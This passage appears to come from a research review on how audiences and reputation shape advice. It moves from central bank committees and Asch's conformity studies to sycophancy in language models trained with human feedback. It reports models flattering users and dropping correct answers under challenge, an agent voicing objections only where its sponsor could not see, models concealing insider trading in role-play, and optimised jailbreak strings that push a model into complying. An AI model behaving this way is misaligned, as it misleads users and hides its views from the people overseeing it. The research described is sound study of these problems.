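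Hansen and colleagues also tried to work out whether publicity helped on balance. They reasoned that if a member's remarks are informative, colleagues should take up the same topics later. By this measure, they found that newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and they concluded that better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. The measure is loose because colleagues can pick up a topic without learning anything useful about it, and it doesn't directly show whether interest rates were better set.

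### When less dissent means better advice

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied the quality of members' advice using 5,570 recommendations from 347 FOMC meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found that disagreement with the chair fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points for governors and four for regional presidents. But they estimate that publicity, and the career concerns it strengthened, made members' recommendations more accurate overall.

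In their model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher interest rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. In slightly simplified form, a member recommends higher rates when

Pr(boom | evidence) ≥ π + ΔR.

Here π is the member's threshold, which is below 0.5 for a hawk, who worries more about inflation, and above 0.5 for a dove, who worries more about recession. Δ is the weight the member puts on reputation, and R is the reputation the member expects to gain by recommending lower rates instead of higher ones. Outsiders try to judge whether the member is an unbiased expert. If they see only the committee's decision, one member's recommendation rarely affects their judgment, so R is small. If they see every recommendation, hawks can gain reputation by sounding less hawkish, and doves by sounding less dovish.

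Suppose a hawk with a threshold of 0.40 thinks a boom is 45% likely. In a secret meeting she recommends higher rates. If publicity raises her threshold by 0.08, to 0.48, she recommends lower rates instead. For a public that minds both kinds of mistake equally, this is better advice, because a recession was more likely than a boom. But if the chair also wants lower rates, she no longer dissents, and anyone counting dissents would call the change conformity.

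Iaryczower and colleagues find that this muting of personal leanings was the main effect of publicity and outweighed the distortions that earlier theories stress. By their estimates, open deliberation led to more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, with a net gain throughout the period. One drawback was that regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts after 1993, apparently because part of the audience they cared about was there. In the model's simulations, larger differences between regions lead to more errors when deliberation is open but have no effect when it is secret.

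The two readings can therefore both be right about dissent and still differ on transparency, because Meade and Stasavage measured how often members disagreed with the chair, while Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members were right. Bias also helps to explain the contrast with the jar experiment. The Zurich voters had no leaning towards red or blue, so publicity had no bias to correct and could only interfere with the evidence.

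Nobody can look up what the correct interest rate was in 1985, so Iaryczower and colleagues infer the state of the economy from economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations. They separate members' leanings from career concerns by comparing behaviour before and after 1993. Their answer depends on the model's assumptions, including that there are only two states and that true experts always recognise the right one. They also leave out the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues found, and including it might make publicity look better still. The fall in voiced dissent is well supported, while the net benefit is plausible but depends on much more modelling.

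Both accounts may also misdescribe what dissenters on the committee know. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) studied members' forecasts and arguments over more than forty years of meetings. They found that members hold distinct and lasting beliefs about how the economy works, so they interpret the same data differently. A dissenter may therefore have neither a bias nor private information. If publicity silences that dissenter, the committee loses a different way of interpreting the data, and measuring the accuracy of one recommendation won't show the loss.

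### Answering in private

Career concerns don't explain the best-known results on conformity, which come from the American psychologist Solomon Asch. In his line-judging task, which Deutsch and Gerard adapted, each participant sat in a group whose other members worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. When they did, participants gave the same answer about a third of the time, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. When participants wrote their answers privately after hearing the others, they agreed with the wrong answer only about one time in eight.

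The participants had no job at stake and little reason to expect to meet the group again. Most of the conformity seems to have come from having to contradict the others out loud. Some conformity remained when participants answered in private, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

### Findings to test on AI agents

Five of these findings are solid enough to be worth testing on AI agents, along with the causes that the human evidence supports:

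- People admit less ignorance and claim more confidence when those who rate them can read what they say. The cause is a reward for a high rating, possibly combined with simply knowing that someone is rating them.
- People who have stated a view in front of a rater are slower to give it up, even when a better-informed colleague contradicts them. The cause is that changing one's mind reveals that one's evidence was weak.
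- When outsiders will read the transcript, newcomers prepare more and take less part in unscripted discussion. The likely cause is career concerns, since newcomers have the most to prove.
- Members voice less disagreement with a chair once outsiders can read the discussion. The cause may be a wish to fit in or a wish to look unbiased, and only a task with a known right answer can show whether the advice got worse.
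- People follow a mistaken majority less often when they answer privately. The main cause is reluctance to contradict others to their faces, which requires no career at all.

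## Approval-seeking learned from human feedback

Asch's participants had no job at stake, but they had spent years learning how people react to being contradicted. A language model's post-training is comparable in one respect, because raters react to its answers. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the model develops approval-seeking, a learned tendency to produce what raters or users are likely to approve of. Its best-studied form is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

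In the dictionary sense, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that recent AI research has largely dropped personal gain from the definition. Researchers treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and leave open whether anything like a motive produces it.

### From raters to rewards

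The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts those choices. In the most common version,

P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.5 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time. Finally, developers train the main model, which at this stage they call the policy, to produce answers that score well.

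In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that commercial assistants dropped correct answers when users challenged them, and judged work more kindly when users said they had written it. They also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

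*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers two explanations for this preference. Raters may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and pick the agreeing answer because they think it is right. Shared misconceptions should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models.

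Averaging over many raters doesn't remove a liking for agreement that they share. Random disagreements cancel out in a large dataset, but a shift that pushes many raters in the same direction remains, and the reward model learns it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about a different bias, the possible effect of stressful working conditions on what raters prefer, though they have no data on stress yet.

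### How training amplifies a mild preference

Training pushes the policy towards higher scores but penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as, the base policy. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal solution:

π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the base policy gives answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised form, training only reweights answers that the model could already give.

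Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does, which is false. The reward model gives 1 to any answer that agrees and 0.5 to any answer that corrects the user. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time and β is 2, agreeing answers have a total weight of 0.30 × e² = 2.22 and corrections have 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90. Agreement's share rises from 30% to 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%, so the model now agrees more often than it corrects, even though raters with this reward gap would choose agreement over correction only 62% of the time.

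Developers can also use a reward model without further training by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the same rewards, this method picks an agreeing answer even if only one of the samples agrees.

| How often the base policy agrees | After training with β = 2 | Best of four samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |

When the base policy rarely agrees, agreement more than doubles but remains rare. The general result explains why. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

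change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than corrections. If training pushes only weakly, this becomes approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. The direction now depends only on the gap between the two average rewards. The term p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 30% but only 0.02 when p is 2%, so a model that is confident of its own answer has little agreement to amplify. Approval-seeking should do more damage where the model is unsure, or where no fact settles the question, as on the promotion committee.

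How often raters prefer agreement is not enough to predict whether training will make a model agree more or less. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is so grovelling that it loses 99% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But to fit the grovelling answers' heavy losses, the reward model must score them very low, which pulls the average reward for agreement slightly below that for correction. Very light training would therefore make the model agree a little less. Stronger training, at β = 2, would instead raise agreement from 30% to about 46%, because it nearly eliminates the grovelling answers and favours the pleasant ones. Training on the preferences of raters who dislike only crude flattery can therefore produce a model that agrees more often and more tactfully.

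### Evidence for the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human preferences favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

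They then sampled answers from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. The mathematics nearly guarantees this pattern, but it was informative that a reward gap measured on one model's answers predicted how sycophancy changed in another's. A version of Llama 3 that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

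The 30% to 40% figure is less reliable. The instruction to agree may also have made the responses warmer, and reward models may score warmth highly. The reward models were also small by commercial standards. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training doesn't always push a model towards agreement.

Changing the reward gives stronger evidence that it causes sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the muscle example it is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. Agreement is hard to detect reliably in practice, since a model can endorse a view through what it leaves out.

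The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, after the public objected to its flattery. OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight in post-training to short-term signals of what users liked. This explanation is consistent with approval-seeking being learned from human feedback, but it is one company's account after the event and not a controlled comparison. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, took the episode as a sign that developers may not notice such behaviour until a model is in use, partly because existing tests looked only for agreement with checkable claims.

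### Whose face the model protects

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice describe a quarrel and hope to hear that they behaved well, without stating a false belief that the chatbot could correct. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the same study, therefore draws on Goffman's idea of face. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, either by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them.

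Eleven models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, and on a sample of 450, its labels matched the majority view of three experts at least 83% of the time.

| What the answer does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

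They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The consensus for every post was that the poster was in the wrong. The models still preserved the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human commenters did.

The commenters were strangers to the poster, and a friend speaking in person would probably have been gentler, so part of the gap may come from comparing a private conversation with an anonymous forum. Another test in *ELEPHANT* avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

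Preference data explain only part of this. Answers to advice queries validated the user in 38% of cases when raters preferred them and 33% when raters rejected them. Preferred answers were also slightly less direct. Training can amplify small differences like these. But models also accept the user's framing far more often than people do, and that habit probably has some other source, because raters showed no significant preference for such answers.

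In all these tests, the face at stake is the user's. The models did nothing to protect a face of their own, and a model that drops a correct answer as soon as someone objects looks unreliable. Approval-seeking makes a speaker give way under challenge, but concern for a reputation for being well informed can make a speaker slower to change their mind, as it did for the observed voters in Fehrler and Hughes's jar experiment.

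Much of the validation depends on the user being the person in the story. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the Reddit posts in the third person, the amount by which GPT-4o validated the poster more than human commenters did fell from 76 points to 32. Its acceptance of the poster's framing did not fall.

A human adviser's reputation can also restrain flattery. A friend who takes your side in a quarrel may have to face the other person next week, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a model lacks the social ties that hold a friend accountable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

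### Approval in 2026

OpenAI said it designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues still found high rates of sycophancy overall, and the problem persists in newer models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a survey of opinions about language research, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to be objective and put accuracy first.

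The difference was larger when a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. Accuracy was 81.9% with the objective instructions, 59.6% with no instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones. The model could therefore have resisted much of the pressure it gave in to when it had no instructions.

Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with one version of the model or use it for feedback on their emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the openly sycophantic versions higher than the uninstructed one, which suggests that more agreement would bring the uninstructed model little extra approval. The quality of the final emails did not differ between versions. The ratings may partly reflect tone, since the objective version was also instructed to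 point out problems in people's reasoning. But training the model on these ratings would still make it less like the objective version, which held on to more correct answers.

A model's score on one test is not a reliable measure of its general level of approval-seeking. Ye and colleagues note that a benchmark based on factual challenges ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while *ELEPHANT* ranked it the least.

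### When agreement is reasonable

A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may be learning from the user. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the user says no. If users are right about such questions 70% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence in yes to 79%. It should be less sure but still answer yes. If the objection comes from a source that is right 95% of the time, confidence falls to 32%, and the model should switch. Counting how often a model switches therefore cannot show whether it flattered the user or gave the evidence its proper weight.

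One way to separate the two is to keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end. It compared their estimates when no outside opinion was given, when a person with a common first name held the opinion, and when the user held it. If models treat an opinion only as evidence, and the user knows no more than the named person, the opinion should shift the estimate equally whichever of them holds it. The table converts the average shifts into their effect on an estimate that starts at 50%.

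| Model | After the named person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Llama, the smallest model, shifted toward an opinion only when it came from the user. GPT-4o mini shifted almost as far when the opinion came from a stranger, so most of its apparent deference to the user was a response to any stated opinion. Attributing the opinion to the user still had a small additional effect on both GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

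Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on newer models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

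Resistance to users is hard to interpret as a virtue, because a model can score well on a sycophancy test by rejecting suggestions whether or not they are correct. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and it tended not to follow the source even when the source was right.

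Reasonable updating therefore probably accounts for much of what researchers have called sycophancy on factual questions, though it doesn't explain the user's extra influence. It also explains social sycophancy less well. A model that tells both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong has heard only one side each time, which partly excuses it, but the human commenters had also heard only one side. *ELEPHANT* and the updating experiments may measure different things, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattery or excessive validation. Reasonable updating is even harder to distinguish from sycophancy when a model depends on the user for its information. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) describes models that deferred to the user's framing of social situations when they had no way to know the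 truth in advance.

### From users to other agents

Raters score answers written for users, so preference training doesn't directly train a model to defer to other agents. The model may do so anyway, because debate software often puts other agents' answers where a user's message would go, and a learned tendency to defer to users could apply to whatever appears there.

The best evidence for a connection between deference to users and deference to credible sources comes from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified 1,000 weights in each model that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks. They also became less likely to follow experts, reference works and tools, including when these would have corrected a mistake, although the researchers had not used such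 sources to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the selection using only credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same.

Deference to users thus shares some mechanisms with responsiveness to other parties, but this doesn't show that the deference spread from users to others. A general readiness to use new information may have come first, and preference training may then have given users some extra weight. The sources in the experiment were also more authoritative than an ordinary peer, and none was another agent in a discussion.

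*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the word "sycophancy" to agents that put harmony ahead of their task in a debate, for example by abandoning a correct answer to match the others' wrong one. This definition describes the behaviour but not its cause. An agent might give way because training rewarded agreement with users, because it took the others' answers as evidence, or because it imitated people in meetings. Removing the names from debate messages can show whether an agent responds to who is speaking. To test whether preference training is the source, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in whether training penalised agreement with users, and count how often each gives way to a mistaken peer. Until someone does that, the idea that deference spreads from users to peers is a reasonable conjecture.

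### A past reward and a present incentive

A committee member with career concerns thinks ahead to the next promotion, but an approval-seeking model doesn't need to anticipate a reward, because training already rewarded approval-seeking and left it as a disposition in the weights. This disposition resembles the unthinking social habits that Leary and Kowalski describe. Some models do reason explicitly about what a grader wants, but the reweighting formula doesn't require such reasoning.

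If a model agrees with a user to gain approval in the current conversation, it should agree less when the user won't see the answer, whereas a learned disposition to agree can continue unchanged. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this by telling models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief influenced the models' answers about as much in both cases. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

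Shapira, Cheng and Orgad take this as support for updating over accommodation. It is evidence against the idea that the models were trying to please a user who was about to read the answer, but much weaker evidence against a learned disposition to please, which would persist after the user had gone. The instructions may also have hidden an audience effect, since the models were told in both cases that the score depended only on factual correctness.

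Preference training also lacks a check that applies to human reputations. The evaluators in Renes and Visser's experiment partly discounted claims of confidence from members who gained by making them. People can likewise discount praise from someone who flatters everyone. A reward model that stays fixed during training gives the thousandth flattering answer the same score as the first, so training keeps rewarding flattery.

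This account explains agreement in general better than it explains the Gemini agent on the promotion committee, which objected only in answers its sponsor would not see. Raters read every answer they compare, so ordinary preference training never rewards a model for agreeing when a particular person can see the answer and objecting when that person can't. Such training can teach a model to agree, but there is no obvious way for it to teach the model when to stop. A model can learn that from pre-training text, which describes many people who give way in a meeting and afterwards tell a friend what they really thought.

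## Consistency with a persona and with earlier words

Pre-training text is also full of people who stick to what they have said. A columnist who opposed a new road in March usually still opposes it in June, and a character who is proud in chapter one rarely turns humble in chapter two without a reason. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn this regularity. It can therefore write like a person standing by their word, even though it has no reputation to protect.

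### How a first remark becomes a position

Suppose a model is continuing a debate about the road, and nothing so far shows which side the next speaker is on. In similar text, half the speakers support the road and make a supportive remark 90% of the time. The other half oppose it and make a supportive remark 10% of the time. The speaker's first remark therefore has a 50% chance of being supportive.

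If the software happens to draw a supportive remark, that remark becomes part of the input. By Bayes' rule, the speaker is now 90% likely to be a supporter, and the chance that the next remark is supportive rises to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

After two supportive remarks it is 89%. The position started at even odds, and by the third sentence the speaker sounds committed, even though nothing in the calculation rewards consistency. A real model doesn't do these sums explicitly, but training it to predict text pushes it towards similar results.

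Some attacks on chatbots exploit a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier words. Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model treats the Assistant as one character among many, describe near-gibberish strings that researchers optimised to make a model begin its reply to a harmful request with words such as "Sure". After that opening, the most likely continuation is to comply.

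People in the training text also concede points and change their minds, so prediction favours whatever a given kind of speaker would probably do when challenged in a given way, which isn't always to be stubborn.

### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an early account of chatbots as role-players. A chatbot's opening instructions describe a character, and the model continues the conversation as someone fitting that description would. The conversation then adds to the description or overwrites it, so users can lead the chatbot into a quite different role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues explain such episodes as the chatbot playing familiar roles from its training text, including the rejected lover.

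They compare the model to an improvising actor who doesn't settle on one character in advance. At any point many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out, as the supportive remarks did in the road debate. On this account, a model that seems to guard its reputation is playing a character who has a reputation to guard.

Shanahan and colleagues limited the account to models that have only been pre-trained, and said that the effect of post-training on it was unclear. This is a serious limitation, because commercial assistants go through extensive post-training.

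The persona selection model, which covers assistants after post-training, predicts that a training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Marks and colleagues apply this to a strange result. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had requested in good faith, and it began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts openly asked for flaws. A programmer who sabotages a client is probably malicious, whereas one who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. Since the code was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the implied character matters.

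Marks and colleagues also discuss evidence that fits their view less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. People rarely contradict themselves like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model failed to combine two ideas of the Assistant, one who answers no to what may be trick questions and one who is knowledgeable. That may be right, but an account that can explain such failures this way is harder to test. They also acknowledge that research on models' internals may exaggerate the support for their view, because the parts that survive from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret.

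It is also uncertain whether characters explain everything an assistant does. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's unfinished message about a coin toss, where heads would lead to a task the Assistant tends to prefer and tails to one it tends to avoid. It continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model it came from gave the two outcomes roughly even chances. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote in the user's part of the conversation.

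Marks and colleagues consider several explanations for this kind of behaviour, ranging from a model with its own goals behind the character to one that only simulates the character. Between these, post-training might teach a model to switch characters, for example to whichever one keeps the user engaged. Its output would then adapt to its audience even if none of the characters cared what the audience thought. More extensive post-training could make such mechanisms more common. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

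The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents tend to break character over many turns when the prompt specifies only a style of speech. An agent's earlier answer is easier to study than its persona, because researchers can remove the answer from the context and leave everything else unchanged.

### Showing a model its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this in two turns. In the first, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In the second, it saw the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The prompt also described advice from a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice matched Gemma's first answer, opposed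 it, or was hidden by "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Kumaran and colleagues counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the first was hidden from Gemma. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When it received no usable advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised the probability Gemma gave to that option by about 21 percentage points, although this gave Gemma no new information about the city.

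They then tested three simpler explanations:

- Gemma might have copied its earlier answer without reprocessing the question. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible, so it was not just copying.
- Text in the context might outweigh knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were in the context. The effect remained, at 17.2% with the answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden.
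- Any visible answer might act as an anchor. They told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be chance.

The last result matters most for reputation because the effect disappeared when the answer was labelled as another model's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. The new label changed slightly more than ownership, since the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which can be a sensible reason to trust that model's answer less than one's own. Even so, seeing its own answer was not a good reason for Gemma to become more confident, because the same weights had produced that answer from the same question and it was not independent evidence.

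### Giving way to contradiction

In the same experiment, Gemma also showed an opposite tendency, overreacting to advice that disagreed with its answer. With its first answer hidden, it reacted to such advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A reaction 2.6 times as large would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. With the first answer visible, Gemma's reaction was still twice as strong as it should have been, after allowing for the boost from seeing that answer.

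Even when the prompt said that the adviser was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two options, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Gemma's own answer was again hidden.

The balance between the two tendencies differed by model. The table shows how often each one changed its answer after opposing advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
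|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |

When the advice was uninformative, GPT-4o dropped its answer 0.7% of the time if the answer was visible, compared with 35% if it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, though, seeing its own answer hardly helped it keep that answer. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

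Approval-seeking could explain the overreaction to disagreement, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest testing models not trained on human feedback. But they would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well, and Gemma gave agreeing advice only about 10% more weight than it deserved. Approval-seeking also can't explain why a model keeps an answer just because it is its own.

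### A secret that nobody chose

In the latitude experiment, the first answer existed before the researchers hid it, but a model can also act consistently with a choice it never made. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it. A chatbot in the first role can play without choosing an object, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

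Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different secret choices in different runs. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

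He also ran the game after writing in the context that the secret choice was number 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep track of a secret if there was one. When he let a model draw an answer at random and added it to the conversation, its later answers followed that choice about 99% of the time.

The models also gave reasons for a randomly drawn answer once it was in their context, although those reasons could not have caused the answer. An agent that defends an earlier vote may likewise be constructing its defence when asked. But not every such explanation is false. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models identified the reason correctly.

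A model that writes a private chain of thought could avoid the problem in 20 questions by recording the object there. Shanahan and colleagues make this point about hidden monologues in general. The secret would exist for as long as the software kept that text in the input. A model may also favour the same object in every run, but this is a standing tendency rather than a decision it made in a particular game.

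### Essays about Putin

Psychologists have long studied people who argue for something they don't believe and then come to believe it a little more. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views. According to the classic theory, the shift should be stronger when people feel they chose to make the argument, because they can't blame anyone else for it.

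Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-4o. It wrote an essay for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then rated him. They told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge, but its ratings still shifted in the essay's direction. In a second study with 900 runs, they either ordered GPT-4o to write for one side or told it that it was free to choose but that one side would be more useful. The ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when it had no choice and by 4.2 when it seemed to have one. Both gaps are enormous by the standards of research on people. The quality of the essays, as rated by another model, did not account for the effect of choice.

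Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had something that functions like a human sense of self. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey objected that slanted text influences whatever a model writes next. They repeated the first study in three versions, in which either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings followed the essay's slant in both cases, so the effect did not require the model to have written it.

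This is a strong objection to using the main result as evidence of a self, but a weaker one to the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test in these experiments. They correctly point out that small changes of wording can affect models in unexpected ways, but that doesn't explain why this particular wording had the effect the theory predicted. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), said that new data invalidated the critics' evidence and denied having claimed that the model was sentient.

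The effect of choice was in doubt even in people before the GPT-4o study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students free to choose whether to write in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes no more than students who were told to. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook result more closely than those students did, possibly because its training text contained many descriptions of that result. The role-play account would lead us to expect this, but nobody has shown that it is the reason.

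The essay study and the latitude study seem to conflict on whether it matters who wrote the earlier text, probably because they measured different things. An essay's arguments and tone can influence later text no matter who wrote the essay, but a one-letter answer contains no argument, so it has little influence unless the model treats it as its own.

### Three things that look like saving face

An agent that refuses to back down in front of others may be defending a visible answer, as Gemma did. It may be playing a character with a career to protect. Or it may be holding a position on its merits, because it reaches the same answer each time it works through the evidence.

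Very little text is enough to establish a role. Marks and colleagues gave a pre-trained Claude model the beginning of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model completed the story by having David put his own ambitions first and give her a lukewarm reference. It could portray this motive even though it had no job of its own at stake.

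Such a character won't necessarily calculate like a real careerist. Shkolnikov had models play an automated trader that had acted on inside information, and asked whether it had received any. Adding an instruction to maximise quarterly returns raised Gemma's tendency to conceal by 12 percentage points and Qwen's by 9 when concealment protected the trader's profits. If the models were pursuing the stated objective, the instruction should have reduced concealment when concealing would forfeit the profits, but it still raised it by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen. The comparison was exploratory, and the models may not have registered the payoffs reliably. But if it holds up, an ambitious role can make a model sound self-serving even where this doesn't serve the character. By contrast, the engineer who reported on the dam became honest when an inspection put honesty in the engineer's interest.

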